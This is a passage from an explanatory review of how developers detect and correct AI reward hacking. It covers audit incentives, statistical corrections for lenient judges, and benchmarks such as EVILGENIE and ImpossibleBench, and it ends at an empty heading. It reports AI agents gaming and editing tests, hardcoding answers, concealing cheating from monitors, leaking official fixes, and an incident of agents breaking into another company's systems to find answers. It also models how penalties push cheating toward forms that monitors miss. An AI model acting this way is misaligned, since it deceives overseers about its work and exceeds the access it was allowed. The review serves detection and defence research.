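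Real models followed the incentives mainly when they were told the payoffs. Zhang and colleagues gave five commercial models a choice of reports, each with its expected payoff. The models overwhelmingly chose to hide influences when the checks depended on the report, and to tell the truth when they did not. When the researchers described only the rule for choosing checks, it affected the models' choices much less. Repeated rounds with feedback moved behaviour in the predicted direction, more clearly in the two strongest models. None of the models had been trained with such checks, and that training might teach them incentives they did not work out for themselves.

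### Honest reports of ability

The choice of whom to check can safely depend on what people report when avoiding a check means giving up as much as cheating could gain. Meir, Wagner and Ben-Porat (2026), in *Truthful Reporting of Competence with Minimal Verification*, design such a rule for a home exam. Students report their own scores, between 0 and 1, and the teacher can call some of them in to verify the scores. The rule must never give honest students less than they deserve, and the lowest grade it can give is −F.

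The teacher chooses a cut-off g. Anyone who reports g or less receives g without a check. The teacher checks a higher report t with probability

(t − g)/(t + F)

and gives the student the reported score if it is right, or −F if it is not. Whatever false score above the cut-off a student reports, the average grade is exactly g. Suppose the cut-off is 0.6, there is no fine, and a student whose true score is 0.7 claims 0.9. The teacher checks a third of such claims, so the student receives 0.9 two thirds of the time and nothing otherwise, an average of 0.6. The truth would have earned 0.7.

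For a claim of 1, the formula becomes (1 − g)/(1 + F), which is the earlier deterrence threshold with g in place of h. Lower claims need fewer checks because students have less to gain from them. With a cut-off of 0.6 and no fine, the teacher checks 40% of students who claim 1 and 25% of those who claim 0.8.

The drawback is that students whose true scores are below the cut-off receive more than those scores warrant. If true scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and there is no fine, raising the cut-off from 0.2 to 0.5 reduces the share of students checked from 48% to 15%, but raises the average excess from 0.02 to 0.125. Meir and colleagues prove that no rule meeting their requirements can do better on both measures than the best choice of cut-off. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026) studies a related problem, in which each audit has a cost and the penalty can depend on both the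 true and the reported type.

The exam resembles asking a language model how likely it is to solve a problem, but the model's answer is harder to check. If a model states an 80% chance and then fails, that one failure doesn't prove the estimate was wrong, so punishing every mismatch would also punish models that report honestly. For such noisy checks, Meir and colleagues propose payments based on proper scoring rules, which pay most on average when the stated probability is the true one. These versions also keep reports honest, but they may need more checks or allow more overpayment than necessary.

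### When penalties favour undetected cheating

The deterrence condition assumes that an agent can't tell which outputs someone will check and that the check will catch cheating. The main objection to punishing what audits find is that if either assumption fails, a penalty may change the form of the cheating instead of stopping it.

In *Blindfold*, Zhu, Zuo and Sun (2026) observe that research on random audits usually assumes the audited system can't see a check coming. An agent that knows no check is coming compares 1 for cheating with h for honest work, so the size of the fine makes no difference. Partial knowledge has a similar effect, because the agent acts on its own estimate of the audit rate at that moment. If honest work is worth 0.6 and the fine is 3, audits deter cheating above a rate of 10%, so a rate of 20% should be ample. But suppose the agent can tell that checks are 38% likely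 on half its tasks and 2% likely on the rest. The average is still 20%, but cheating on the second half earns an expected 0.92 per task, compared with 0.6 for honest work.

*Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation* (Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen, 2024) presents a theory in which an agent that can't tell whether a task is a test can have reason to behave well on real tasks too.

Hochberg (2026), in *Fixed or just hidden?*, examines what happens when a monitor catches some kinds of cheating more often than others. Hochberg calls cheating concealed if the monitor detects it less often than overt cheating, whatever the reason, so the term doesn't imply an intention to hide. Suppose the monitor detects overt cheating with probability D and concealed cheating with a lower probability d. Either kind costs k in effort, concealment costs a further c, and a cheat that the monitor detects loses its reward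 of 1. The average payoffs are

overt cheating: 1 − D − k
concealed cheating: 1 − d − c − k.

Concealed cheating earns more than overt cheating when the penalty it avoids is larger than its extra cost, or D − d > c. For example, if D is 90%, d is 20%, and both costs are 0.05, overt cheating earns 0.05 and concealed cheating earns 0.70. Without the penalty, overt cheating would earn 0.95 and concealed cheating 0.90, so the penalty reverses which one earns more.

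Whether concealed cheating then spreads depends on how much honest work earns. On a task that has no honest solution, giving up earns nothing, so concealed cheating is the better choice unless d exceeds 1 − c − k, which is 90% in the example. On a task that the model can certainly solve, honest work might earn 0.8 after subtracting the effort it takes. That is more than the 0.70 from concealed cheating, so the penalty is enough to deter cheating. If the model is unsure whether the task can be solved and puts the chance that it is impossible at w, honest work earns 0.8 × (1 − w). This falls below 0.70 once w exceeds 12.5%, and the penalty then no longer deters concealed cheating.

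A larger fine increases the advantage of concealed cheating over overt cheating. A large enough fine can still make concealed cheating worse than giving up, but only if the monitor flags concealed cheating more often than it flags honest behaviour. If the monitor flags 10% of honest outputs, the fine in the example would have to exceed seven times the reward. At 20% or more, no fine is enough. Developers can't calculate the necessary fine from the monitor's reports, because the reports don't show how much cheating the monitor misses.

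The number of detected cheats can fall even when the penalty has not worked. In one of Hochberg's simulations, the share of outputs flagged by the monitor fell about tenfold, although concealed cheating had replaced overt cheating on every impossible task. Comparing the monitor's results with those of an independent monitor can help to show whether cheating has declined or become concealed. Concealed cheating may be rare at first, so a penalty can work for a while before it fails.

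The model is a simplification, and no one has tested its conditions in language model training. Hochberg lists nine experiments with broadly consistent results. In one, a developer penalised a reasoning model whenever a second model caught it cheating. After long training, the reasoning model still cheated but no longer revealed its intent. None of the nine experiments measured the costs and detection rates in the formulas.

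Some of Hochberg's own data suggest the opposite. In 266 training runs from an earlier study, coding models received a reward for passing a visible test and a penalty when a probe of their internal activity suggested deception. The models often passed the visible test but failed hidden ones, and Hochberg counted the runs in which the two pass rates differed by more than 30 percentage points. Gaps this large occurred in 72% of 29 comparable runs without a penalty, and in 53%, 34% and 14% of runs as the penalty grew. Apparent cheating was less common when penalties were heavier. But these penalties applied throughout training, and Hochberg's model concerns penalties that developers add after cheating has become common.

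The objection is weaker when an audit checks the work itself instead of looking for signs of cheating. If a strict grader recognises every wrong answer, it catches overt and concealed cheating equally often, so concealment gains nothing. This was true of the audits by Moya and colleagues and by Wang and colleagues, because the strict grader defined which answers counted as correct. Outside such experiments, strict graders make mistakes too, and penalties can then favour the false passes they miss.

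### Removing the reward and paying for honesty

The first of Hochberg's two alternatives to relying on a penalty alone is to remove the reward for all cheating, detected or not, for instance by repairing the test that accepted it. In the example, concealed cheating would then earn −0.10 and giving up would earn 0, so cheating would always score lower than giving up. Attempts might decline slowly if the loss from cheating is small. But developers can repair only the flaws they find, so the least visible forms of cheating may still be rewarded.

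The other is to keep the penalty but also pay the model for reporting that a task can't be solved. The developer checks a share s of these reports and pays nothing for those that prove false. If the payment is r and the model believes that the task is impossible with probability w, a report earns on average

r × (1 − s(1 − w)).

To displace concealed cheating, this reward must exceed the 0.70 that such cheating earns in the example, which puts it close to the full reward for solving a task.

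Checking too few or too many reports creates bad incentives. Suppose the reward for reporting a task as impossible is 0.9. If the developer checks only 10% of reports, a report earns at least 0.81 on average, more than the 0.8 for solving the task, so the model has no reason to attempt anything. If the developer checks half, reporting is risky when the model is unsure, because a report earns nothing if a check shows that the task was solvable. Concealed cheating is then still the best choice when the model thinks the chance that a task is impossible is between 12.5% and 56%. Checking about a quarter of reports avoids both problems, but the model still gives up on every task it thinks is more than 12.5% likely to be impossible. The developer can't calculate the right share without knowing how often the monitor misses concealed cheating.

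OpenAI is introducing rewards of this kind after an incident in July 2026. Hochberg recounts that the company's agents, while working on a cybersecurity benchmark, broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, to look for the answers. The benchmark has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on a shared message board. The incident fits the prediction that cheating concentrates on tasks that seem impossible, though it doesn't show that earlier penalties had taught the agents to conceal anything. OpenAI's expanded graders give credit when a model recognises that a task is broken, asks for more information or stops without doing harm. The company also leaves the training reward unchanged when its misalignment monitors flag an output, so that training doesn't favour outputs that escape the monitors.

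Timing may matter as much as the size of the reward. Hochberg simulated a small network that used the same parameters for solvable and impossible tasks. In some runs, the reward for reports was introduced together with the penalty, after cheating had already spread. Reports then failed to replace concealed cheating by the end of training in about half of the runs with the simplest training method and in all runs with Adam, a widely used method. This was probably because the network also learned from solvable tasks, where reporting a task as impossible was false and earned less than honest work, which made the network less likely to report at all. Rewarding honest reports from the start of training prevented the failure in nearly all runs.

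## Estimating true success from a few strict grades

Developers can use audits to correct a score as well as a training run. If they have lenient grades for every output and strict grades for a small random sample, they can use the sample to estimate how far off the lenient grades are, then adjust the overall score. The adjustment can use either the lenient grader's two error rates (how often it passes bad outputs and how often it fails good ones) or its average error.

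### Correcting with error rates

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the older method in 1978, to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Their estimator solves the score identity for the true success rate:

true success rate = (measured score − false-pass rate) / (1 − false-pass rate − false-fail rate).

Suppose a judging model passes 70% of a model's outputs, and strict grades show that it accepts 30% of wrong outputs and rejects 5% of right ones. The estimated true success rate is (0.70 − 0.30)/(0.95 − 0.30), or about 61.5%.

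Now suppose the false-pass rate rises to 50%, perhaps because training has made the model's wrong answers more persuasive, but the judge still passes 70% of answers, so the pass rate alone doesn't reveal the change. The old error rates still give an estimated success rate of 61.5%, but the true rate is 0.20/0.45, or 44%.

### Correcting with the average error

Prediction-powered inference, a method from 2023, estimates true success by taking the average lenient grade and subtracting the average amount by which the lenient grades exceeded the strict ones in the sample. It does not require the lenient grader's error rates.

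Suppose the judge grades 2,000 outputs and a strict grader checks 200 of them, chosen at random. The strict grader finds 123 right and 77 wrong. The judge had passed 117 of the right outputs and 23 of the wrong ones, so it made 23 false passes and 6 false fails. It therefore passed 17 more of the 200 outputs than the strict grader did, an excess of 8.5 percentage points. If the judge also passes 70% of the other 1,800 outputs, the estimate of true success is 70% minus 8.5 points, or 61.5%, which matches the strict grader's pass rate on the sample.

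After the drift, subtracting the old 8.5 points would give the same wrong answer as using the old error rates. A fresh sample of 200 would contain about 89 right outputs, 55 false passes and 4 false fails. The correction would be 25.5 points and the estimate 44.5%. Using fresh error rates would also correct the Rogan-Gladen estimate.

A refinement called PPI++ starts from the strict grades and uses the cheap ones to adjust for luck in the sample:

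estimate = strict average in the sample + λ × (cheap average outside the sample − cheap average in the sample).

If the judge passes 74% of the sample but only 70% of the other outputs, the sample was probably a little too easy, so the estimate should come down by some fraction λ of the 4-point gap. Setting λ to 1 gives ordinary prediction-powered inference, and setting it to 0 ignores the judge. The best value here is about 0.66, which would lower the estimate by 2.6 points.

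### Which correction is more precise

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) derives the variance of each estimator. Its formulas give the following standard errors, in percentage points, for 200 outputs with strict grades and 1,800 with only cheap grades. The true success rate is 61.5% in both columns.

| Method | Judge in the example | Judge with both error rates at 40% |
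|---|---|---|
| Strict grades alone | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| Rogan-Gladen | 4.0 | 18.3 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 2.8 | 4.6 |
| PPI++ | 2.6 | 3.4 |

The Rogan-Gladen estimate is less precise than the average of the 200 strict grades. It uses those grades only to measure the judge, not to measure the model directly. It also divides by Youden's index, which is 0.65 in the first column and 0.2 in the second, so a weak judge magnifies every sampling error. PPI++ is less affected by a weak judge because λ shrinks towards zero as the judge gets worse.

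In the first column, PPI++ makes 200 strict grades as informative as about 350 alone. Even with unlimited grades from the judge, that would rise only to about 380. The limit depends on the squared correlation between the judge's grades and the strict grades, which is 0.48 for this judge and 0.04 for the weaker one.

Chen and colleagues confirmed the pattern in simulations with 2,000 outputs, of which 20 to 200 had strict labels. When both error rates were 40%, the Rogan-Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as those from PPI++. With only 20 strict labels, the Rogan-Gladen estimate was also noticeably biased. Ordinary prediction-powered inference is unbiased at any sample size if the sample is random.

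They then used real votes from Chatbot Arena, comparing Claude Opus 4 with three other models. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 acted as judges, and human votes on a random tenth of the 414 to 494 contests in each comparison served as strict grades. For half of the combinations of judge and model pair, the intervals around the uncorrected judge scores never contained the true win rate. The corrected 90% intervals were too wide to be useful, at 27 to 30 points with PPI++ and 76 to 96 points with Rogan-Gladen. The 41 to 49 human votes alone would give intervals of about 24 to 26 points by the usual formula, so the judges, whose Youden's indices were only 0.14 to 0.46, seem to have added nothing.

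When strict grades are this scarce, outside assumptions about the judge can help. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) estimates the success rate and the judge's error rates together, restricting the error rates to a plausible range calculated from the strict sample. This lowered the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with other methods that treat all outputs alike. Splitting the outputs by how confident the judge was, and applying the method to each group separately, lowered it by up to about 30%.

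If a developer assumes incorrect error rates, collecting more data will not remove the resulting bias. The formulas of Shen and colleagues also show that which rate matters more depends on how common failures are. When only 5% of outputs are failures, a small mistake in the assumed false-fail rate causes 19 times as much bias as an equal mistake in the false-pass rate. When 90% are failures, the false-pass rate matters nine times as much as the false-fail rate.

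### Reusing a correction for another model

The one advantage of the Rogan-Gladen method is that a judge's error rates might carry over from one model to the next. Suppose a second model is right 80% of the time, and the judge still passes 30% of wrong outputs and fails 5% of right ones. The judge passes 82% of the model's outputs, and the estimator correctly returns 80%. Subtracting the old 8.5 points would give 73.5%, which is too low because a better model produces fewer wrong outputs for the judge to pass. Prediction-powered inference therefore needs new strict grades for every model.

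But error rates often differ between models, and correcting every model's score with the same rates can then be worse than not correcting at all. In Fiedler's biology comparison, the judge's raw scores put Gemma 12.7 points behind Qwen instead of 4.8 points ahead. Using the same error rates for both models divides the gap between their scores by Youden's index, here about 0.38, so Gemma then appeared to be 33 points behind, with a 95% interval of 19 to 49 points.

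Measuring the error rates separately for each model removed the false confidence but gave an interval from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead. PPI++, with a separate sample for each model, correctly put Gemma ahead, by 14.9 points, but its interval of 5.9 to 23.7 points missed the true difference. The method is nearly unbiased over repeated random samples, so the miss may have come from an unlucky split of the questions.

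Fiedler recommends measuring Youden's index for each model before sharing a correction. A clear difference is a good reason not to share, but models with similar indices can still need different corrections. A judge with false-pass and false-fail rates of 30% and 5% on one model, and 10% and 25% on another, has an index of 0.65 on both, yet it would score the models 20 points apart even if they were equally good. In mathematics, where the indices did not clearly differ, the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind although the models were almost tied. The check also requires strict grades for both models, which offsets much of the reduction in strict grading that sharing provides.

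Reusing a correction on a new kind of task is also risky. In *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) studied a related correction that converts a judge's scores into probabilities. They moved it between tasks 1,176 times, using 13 judges, and tested whether the difference in accuracy between the old and new tasks predicted failure. The correlation was 0.25, with an interval that included zero, and it fell to 0.09 for answers from a second model.

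### How many strict grades to collect

A developer needs about 365 strict grades to estimate a success rate near 61.5% to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence. Using PPI++ with a very large number of grades from the judge in the example, the developer would need about 190 strict grades. Halving the margin requires four times as many strict grades in either case.

Relatively few strict grades are enough to show that false passes are rare. If 5% of a grader's passes were false, the chance of finding none in a random sample of 60 passes would be 0.95⁶⁰, or 4.6%. So if strict grading finds no false passes in such a sample, we can be 95% confident that at most about 5% of the grader's passes are false. When an audit finds no false passes, this upper limit is about 3 divided by the number of passes audited, so a limit of 1% requires auditing about 300.

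A single false pass among the 60 raises the limit to 7.7%. Auditing 93 passes and finding only one false would bring it back to 5%. These limits apply to the share of passes that are false. The false-pass rate is the share of wrong outputs that pass, so the developer needs wrong outputs to measure it, and they may be scarce. If a model is right 90% of the time, a random audit of 200 outputs finds only about 20 wrong ones, so a measured false-pass rate of 30% would have a standard error of about 10 points.

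A developer who already has a pool of strictly graded answers can choose how many right and wrong ones to test the judge on. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) derives the split that gives the shortest Rogan-Gladen interval. In the running example, this split has slightly more wrong answers than right ones, even though right answers are more common, because the judge's grades are less predictable on wrong answers.

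### Auditing some outputs more often

Random audits use many strict grades on outputs that the judge almost certainly graded correctly. A developer can instead audit outputs with doubtful grades more often, as long as the calculation corrects for the uneven sampling. The usual method, inverse-probability weighting, gives each audited output a weight of one divided by its probability of being audited.

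Suppose 400 of the 2,000 outputs are doubtful and 1,600 look clear. The developer audits 200 of the doubtful outputs and 100 of the clear ones. False passes outnumber false fails by 61 among the audited doubtful outputs and by 3 among the audited clear ones. Each audited doubtful output represents 2 outputs and each audited clear one represents 16, so the estimated excess is 122 + 48 = 170 passes, or 8.5 percentage points. Treating all 300 audits as a simple random sample would put the excess at 64 out of 300, or 21 points, and lower the estimate of true success to 49%.

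Every output needs some chance of an audit, because weighting can't correct for outputs that the developer never checks. If the clear outputs had no chance of an audit, the 48 excess passes among them would go uncorrected. Very small chances add noise, as they do when audits correct training. At a 1% chance, one false pass found in an audit moves the estimate for 2,000 outputs by 5 points. In the worst-case intervals that *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (2026) uses, halving the minimum chance doubles the uncertainty in the correction.

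*Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) derives the best way to divide a fixed audit budget among outputs. Each output's chance of being audited should be proportional to the standard deviation of its strict grade, given everything known before the audit, and should not fall below a set minimum. An output with a 50% chance of being right should be about five times as likely to be audited as one with a 99% chance.

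The method estimates these standard deviations from earlier audits, choosing outputs to audit at random until it has at least 30 strict grades. It does not rely on how confident the judges seem, since a judge can be confident and wrong. On Chatbot Arena data, it needed about 870 human labels to reach an interval 10 points wide, compared with about 1,100 for the best competing method. The reduction in labels depends on how much the uncertainty varies between outputs. If every output is equally uncertain, random auditing is already the best choice.

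### Looking at results as they arrive

Developers usually look at an audit's results before it finishes, but ordinary confidence intervals are valid only if they wait. If someone runs a test with a 5% false positive rate at ten evenly spaced points and stops at the first significant result, the real false positive rate is about 19%. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (2026) contrasts methods that set the sample size in advance with confidence sequences, which Darling and Robbins introduced in 1967. A 95% confidence sequence is a series of intervals with a 95% chance that all of them contain the true value, so a developer can check the results after every grade and stop at any time.

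Many of these methods work like a series of bets. Suppose a developer wants to show that fewer than 5% of passes are false. An imaginary gambler starts with £1 and bets against the claim that the share is 5% or more. Each genuine pass multiplies the money by 1.025, and each false pass multiplies it by 0.525. If exactly 5% of passes are false, the bet is fair, since 0.95 × 1.025 + 0.05 × 0.525 = 1. If more are false, the gambler loses money on average. A gambler who can't expect to make a profit has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching £20, however long the betting lasts. The developer can therefore reject the claim with 95% confidence as soon as the gambler reaches £20.

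With these bets, 122 genuine passes in a row are enough to reach £20, and each false pass adds about 26 to the number needed. A bolder gambler could multiply the money by 1/0.95 after each genuine pass and reach £20 after 59, almost the same number as in the fixed audit, but would lose everything at the first false pass. An audit that lets us look at any time therefore needs more passes than the fixed one mostly because its bets are sized to survive a few false passes.

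Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Conformal Selective Acting*, use a test of this kind to decide when a model may release its answers. Their method is meant for organisations, such as hospitals, that run their own model and have agreed to a limit on the share of released answers that fail a check. The system releases an answer only if the model's confidence clears a threshold that the test has approved. When checks are expensive, the system checks only a random fraction of outputs and weights each result by the inverse of that fraction. On mathematics problems with a failure limit of 40%, they obtained these averages over 20 runs.

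| Share of outputs checked | Outputs before first approval | Checks made by then | Runs that exceeded the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 70 | 70 | 1 of 20 |
| 50% | 138 | 69 | 3 of 20 |
| 20% | 312 | 62 | 6 of 20 |
| 10% | 705 | 71 | 6 of 20 |

The third column, the product of the first two, hardly changes. Sparse checking required about the same number of checks for approval but spread them over a longer period, in which the system released nothing. The savings came after approval, when the system continued to check only a tenth of the outputs.

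The results in the last column are less reassuring. Khosravi and Huo prove that the guarantee holds at any checking rate, but with their settings it allows violations in up to a fifth of runs. Six violations in 20 runs is more than a fifth, but could be due to chance. Still, violations became more common as checks became sparser, even though the system was releasing fewer answers, and the experiment is too small to tell whether chance explains this.

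### Errors that move during training

Sequential tests allow repeated looks, but they don't make old strict grades valid for a changed model. Even if the judge stays the same, training can cause a drift like the one in the example by moving the model towards wrong answers that the judge accepts. This seems to have happened with the weak rubric grader that Mahmoud and colleagues studied. Error rates measured on the original model's answers would not have shown it.

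The safest remedy is a new random audit at each checkpoint whose score matters. An audit of 200 outputs would usually reveal a drift as large as the one in the example, but 50 might not. Pooling audits from several checkpoints gives a narrower interval, but it estimates the average success of several models, and if true success is falling, that average will be too high for the latest one. The audit theory of Moya and colleagues assumes that the grader and the mix of prompts stay fixed throughout training, but developers add tests and reorder tasks during training, and either change can alter the error rates.

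### When the strict grader is fooled

All these methods estimate the score the strict grader would give if it graded every output. If the strict grader makes systematic errors, more audits make the estimate more precise but don't correct those errors. In the running example, a strict grader that accepts 10% of wrong outputs would put the success rate at 65.4% instead of 61.5%. The limit on the failure rate in Khosravi and Huo's method likewise covers only failures that the check can detect. If the check misses half of all failures, a certified limit of 5% allows a real failure rate of up to 10%.

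A strict grader can also become more lenient as it works. *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency* (2026) tested models that look for errors in worked solutions. Qwen3.6-27B flagged errors in correct solutions about 3 percentage points less often when the conversation contained an earlier audit than when it contained a neutral exchange. The shift appeared with all five wordings of the request. Starting a new conversation for each audit avoids this problem.

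No statistical correction can detect a strict grader's errors from its verdicts alone. *Decision-Observable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves a version of this for a system that learns from easily obtained scores and replies to its audits but has no access to verified outcomes. The proof compares two worlds that look identical to the system, as Moya and colleagues did for lenient graders, and shows that the system does no better than chance in at least one of them. Telling the two worlds apart requires observing the outcome itself, for instance by running the repaired program on the inputs that the original failed on.

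## Telling inflated passes from real ability

A strict grader can show that an output is right, but not how the system produced it. For example, an agent may submit a working fix that it copied from the project's website. Evaluators have to compare the score with other evidence to find out how much of it reflects ability. This evidence can include results on hidden tests, a review of the agent's work, or a second run without access to the answers.

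### Hidden tests and model reviewers

In *EVILGENIE*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) compared several ways of catching coding agents that game their tests. The agents worked on 154 hard programming problems, in folders where they could read and change the tests. The researchers held back 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten. They also checked whether the agent had altered the test files, and used language models to judge whether each finished program was a genuine attempt. A person then reviewed the programs that any of these methods flagged.

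A program that passes the visible tests and fails a hidden one is suspicious, but it may only contain an honest mistake. On 145 problems whose tests matched their descriptions, three commercial agents (OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and Google's Gemini CLI) produced nine such programs. Two had the expected answers written into them, and three used shortcuts that worked for only some inputs. The other four were genuine attempts that ran too slowly or missed an unusual case. The hidden tests also failed to catch some gaming. Three more shortcuts from Claude Code passed every test, and so did a program from Gemini CLI, which had changed the test file.

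Gabor and colleagues found the model judges highly effective on these problems, and the hidden tests added little. How much the judges missed is less certain, because the researchers only spot-checked the unflagged programs.

The hidden tests in this experiment were a random sample from the same pool as the visible ones, so they probably missed many of the same errors. Hidden tests can reveal much more when they check something different, such as the combinations of features that Zhao and colleagues tested. However, failures on such tests may also reflect a lack of ability.

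A reviewer can also catch gaming that correctness tests allow. On a benchmark that asks agents to speed up real software, GPT-5 reviewed the patches against a written rubric and flagged about 30% of attempts on average. In 18% of attempts, the patch passed the correctness tests but was still flagged. Some of these patches gained speed by deleting a feature that the tests did not cover. When the benchmark also required 95% of a human expert's speed-up, the share of gamed patches that got through fell to between 1% and 5%. The stricter requirement therefore removed most of the gaming without anyone having to judge how the agent had worked.

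### Tasks with no honest solution

Nine problems in *EVILGENIE* had tests that rejected valid answers or contradicted the problem description. The agents wrote in the expected answers 22% to 44% of the time on these problems, compared with at most 2.1% on the others.

For *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) had a model alter the tests of existing coding tasks so that no program could both follow the description and pass. In one task, the description implies that a function should return 2, but the altered test expects 3. The researchers told the agents being tested to follow the description, leave the tests alone and report any test that seemed wrong. A pass therefore shows that the agent broke its instructions.

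GPT-5 passed 76% of the tasks based on SWE-bench Verified when one expected value was wrong, and 54% when the tests contradicted each other. On short, self-contained problems with one wrong value, it passed only 2.9%. Zhong and colleagues discarded any altered SWE-bench task that the official fix or an empty patch could pass. They could not do the same check on the short problems because they had no official solutions for them.

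These rates measure how often a model games its tests when it can't pass them honestly. They don't show how much gaming inflates an ordinary score, because most ordinary tasks can be solved honestly. The rates also depend heavily on what the agent is told and allowed to do. On short problems with contradictory tests, stricter instructions cut GPT-5's rate from 92% to 1%, but o3's fell only to 33%. On the larger tasks, letting the agent stop and ask for human help cut GPT-5's rate from 54% to 9% but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

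Because any agent that passes these tasks must have cheated, researchers can also use them to measure how much cheating a reviewer misses. Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 reviewed transcripts, which record everything an agent did during a task, and caught 86% to 89% of the cheating on the short problems. On the larger tasks, Sonnet caught 42% to 50% and Opus 57% to 65%. In one missed case, the task was to replace some outdated settings, but the altered test expected an outdated setting to take priority. The agent wrote code that passed the test and described it as backward compatibility, and the reviewer accepted this explanation.

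The number of passes that such a reviewer flags is a lower bound on the number that were gamed. For example, if a reviewer catches 60% of gamed passes, never flags an honest one, and flags 12% of all passes, then 20% of all passes were gamed. The judges in *EVILGENIE* probably did better because they had to read only a single program, while the reviewers here had to follow changes across several files.

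### Changing the names

Some gaming leaves nothing unusual in a transcript, because the answer exploits something the grader doesn't check. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) studied puzzles in which a model reads descriptions of trains and must find the rule that separates eastbound trains from westbound ones. A correct answer might be that a train is eastbound if it has a red car. A checker that tests only whether the answer labels the given trains correctly will also accept a list of the eastbound trains by name.

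To tell a real rule from a list of names, the researchers renamed every train and car, left colours and other attributes unchanged, and checked the same answer again. Only a real rule still works after the renaming.

The GPT-5 and Olmo 3 models, which were trained using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, regularly produced answers that passed the first check and failed the second. GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Ministral, which had no such training, never did. Across all models, 40 such answers came from the ten easier levels and 458 from the ten harder ones. GPT-5-mini produced none at low reasoning effort, 32 at medium and 84 at high. Some answers contained a list disguised as a rule.

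These models differ in many ways, so the comparison can't show that the training caused the behaviour. Helff and colleagues therefore trained two copies of one model with the same method, rewarding one with the ordinary checker and the other with the checker that changed the names. In the first copy, a gap between the two checks opened midway through training and kept growing, while in the second it stayed near zero. This is good evidence that the model learned the shortcut because of the lenient checker, although it comes from a single kind of puzzle.

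Changing the names catches only answers that depend on names. A rule that fits the given trains by coincidence would pass both checks. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) reports a more elaborate example from training teams of agents on 147 kinds of task. One task was to write a C compiler, and the grader changed the names and spacing in its sample programs to expose memorised outputs. One team's compiler contained a table of stored outputs that ignored names and spacing. It handled all 518 altered programs correctly and scored 1,247, compared with 289 for the best genuine compiler. When the researchers also changed the programs' structure, the table failed on 98.6% of them. They consider generating new programs for every test the only complete remedy.

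### Scores that look wrong

A sudden jump in a benchmark score is sometimes the first sign of gaming. *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, by Adams, Patankar and Martin, describes a training run at Poolside, a company that builds coding models. Over one weekend, the model's score on SWE-Bench Pro rose 20% to about 64%, which would have put it above much larger models at the top of the leaderboard. Its scores on other benchmarks did not show the same jump.

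A jump on only one benchmark is suspicious because better coding should also raise scores on similar benchmarks. A trick may work on only one of them, and a model can quickly start using it often once training rewards it. Luck does not plausibly explain a large jump, since chance moves a score on a test of several hundred tasks by only about two points.

The agent had been finding the official fixes in the projects' stored histories. After Poolside removed these, transcripts showed agents looking for the fixes on the projects' public pages, and then in web archives and package collections. Adams and colleagues saw similar behaviour in other companies' agents. Blocking the web entirely was impractical because many tasks need it. Some searches are also hard to classify. One agent, for example, found a published program that solved a related problem and used it for inspiration, as a human programmer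 might.

Comparing scores across benchmarks would not reveal a trick that works on all of them, or one that spreads slowly. It can also wrongly suggest gaming when a model learns a skill that only one benchmark requires. A jump on one benchmark therefore doesn't prove gaming, but it is a reason to read the transcripts.

Another warning sign is many runs with exactly the same score. When Zarov and colleagues asked agents to write an interpreter, a program that runs other programs, 53 of 225 runs scored 28.74. A program could earn that score, 75% of the best honest result, by reporting an error for every input. The researchers now test their graders with such trivial programs, which should score about zero.

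The researchers also audited the training run every one to three days, examining what the three highest-scoring runs in each kind of task had done. They had to repeat the audits because blocking one way of gaming a task often led to another. After they removed the official fixes from the project histories in one collection of coding tasks, 24 of the 66 runs in one audit downloaded the project's code or the fix from the internet. Those runs scored an average of 0.58, compared with 0.05 for the rest.

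### A monitor kept out of training

A monitor becomes less informative if training has rewarded a model for escaping it. To detect this, Hochberg proposes a divergence test, which compares the training monitor with an independent one that developers never use for training or for choosing between versions of the model. Suppose the training monitor catches concealed cheating with probability d and the independent monitor catches it with a higher probability d′. If a share κ of runs contain concealed cheating, the expected difference between the shares of runs they flag is

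(d′ − d)κ.

For example, suppose a tenth of runs contain concealed cheating. If the training monitor detects it in 20% of those runs (d) and the independent monitor detects it in 60% (d′), they flag 2% and 6% of all runs for it, respectively. If no runs contain concealed cheating, the expected difference between the two monitors' flag rates is zero.

The formula assumes that both monitors catch overt cheating equally often and that neither flags honest work. If the independent monitor wrongly flagged 4% of honest runs and the training monitor flagged none, the same four-point difference would appear without any cheating. Developers therefore have to measure both monitors' error rates on runs already known to be honest or cheating. Tasks with no honest solution could provide some of the cheating runs.

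The test can also miss cheating that is hidden from both the training monitor and the independent one, because the two will then agree. Hochberg cites an experiment in which models trained to evade one monitor also evaded some that were not used in training. The independent monitor should therefore rely on a different kind of evidence from the training monitor. In Hochberg's simulation, the independent monitor flagged about six times as many runs as the training monitor after a penalty had favoured concealment, but nobody has yet tried the test on a language model in training.

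Hochberg examined a related check in the 266 coding runs described earlier. Training can change a model's internal activity so that the deception probe used in those runs no longer detects deception. The check therefore feeds the trained model's answers to the original model and applies the probe to the original model's internal activity.

In 119 of the runs, the trained model had a low deception score. In 75 of these, its pass rate was more than 10 points higher on the visible test than on all the tests. The check flagged 42 of the 75 and missed 33, including 19 in which the gap exceeded 30 points. Finding the missed runs required running the additional tests. The check also flagged 10 of the 44 runs without a gap of more than 10 points. Honest mistakes can also cause these gaps, so the figures don't measure how well the check detects deliberate deception.

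### Shortcuts that go unmentioned

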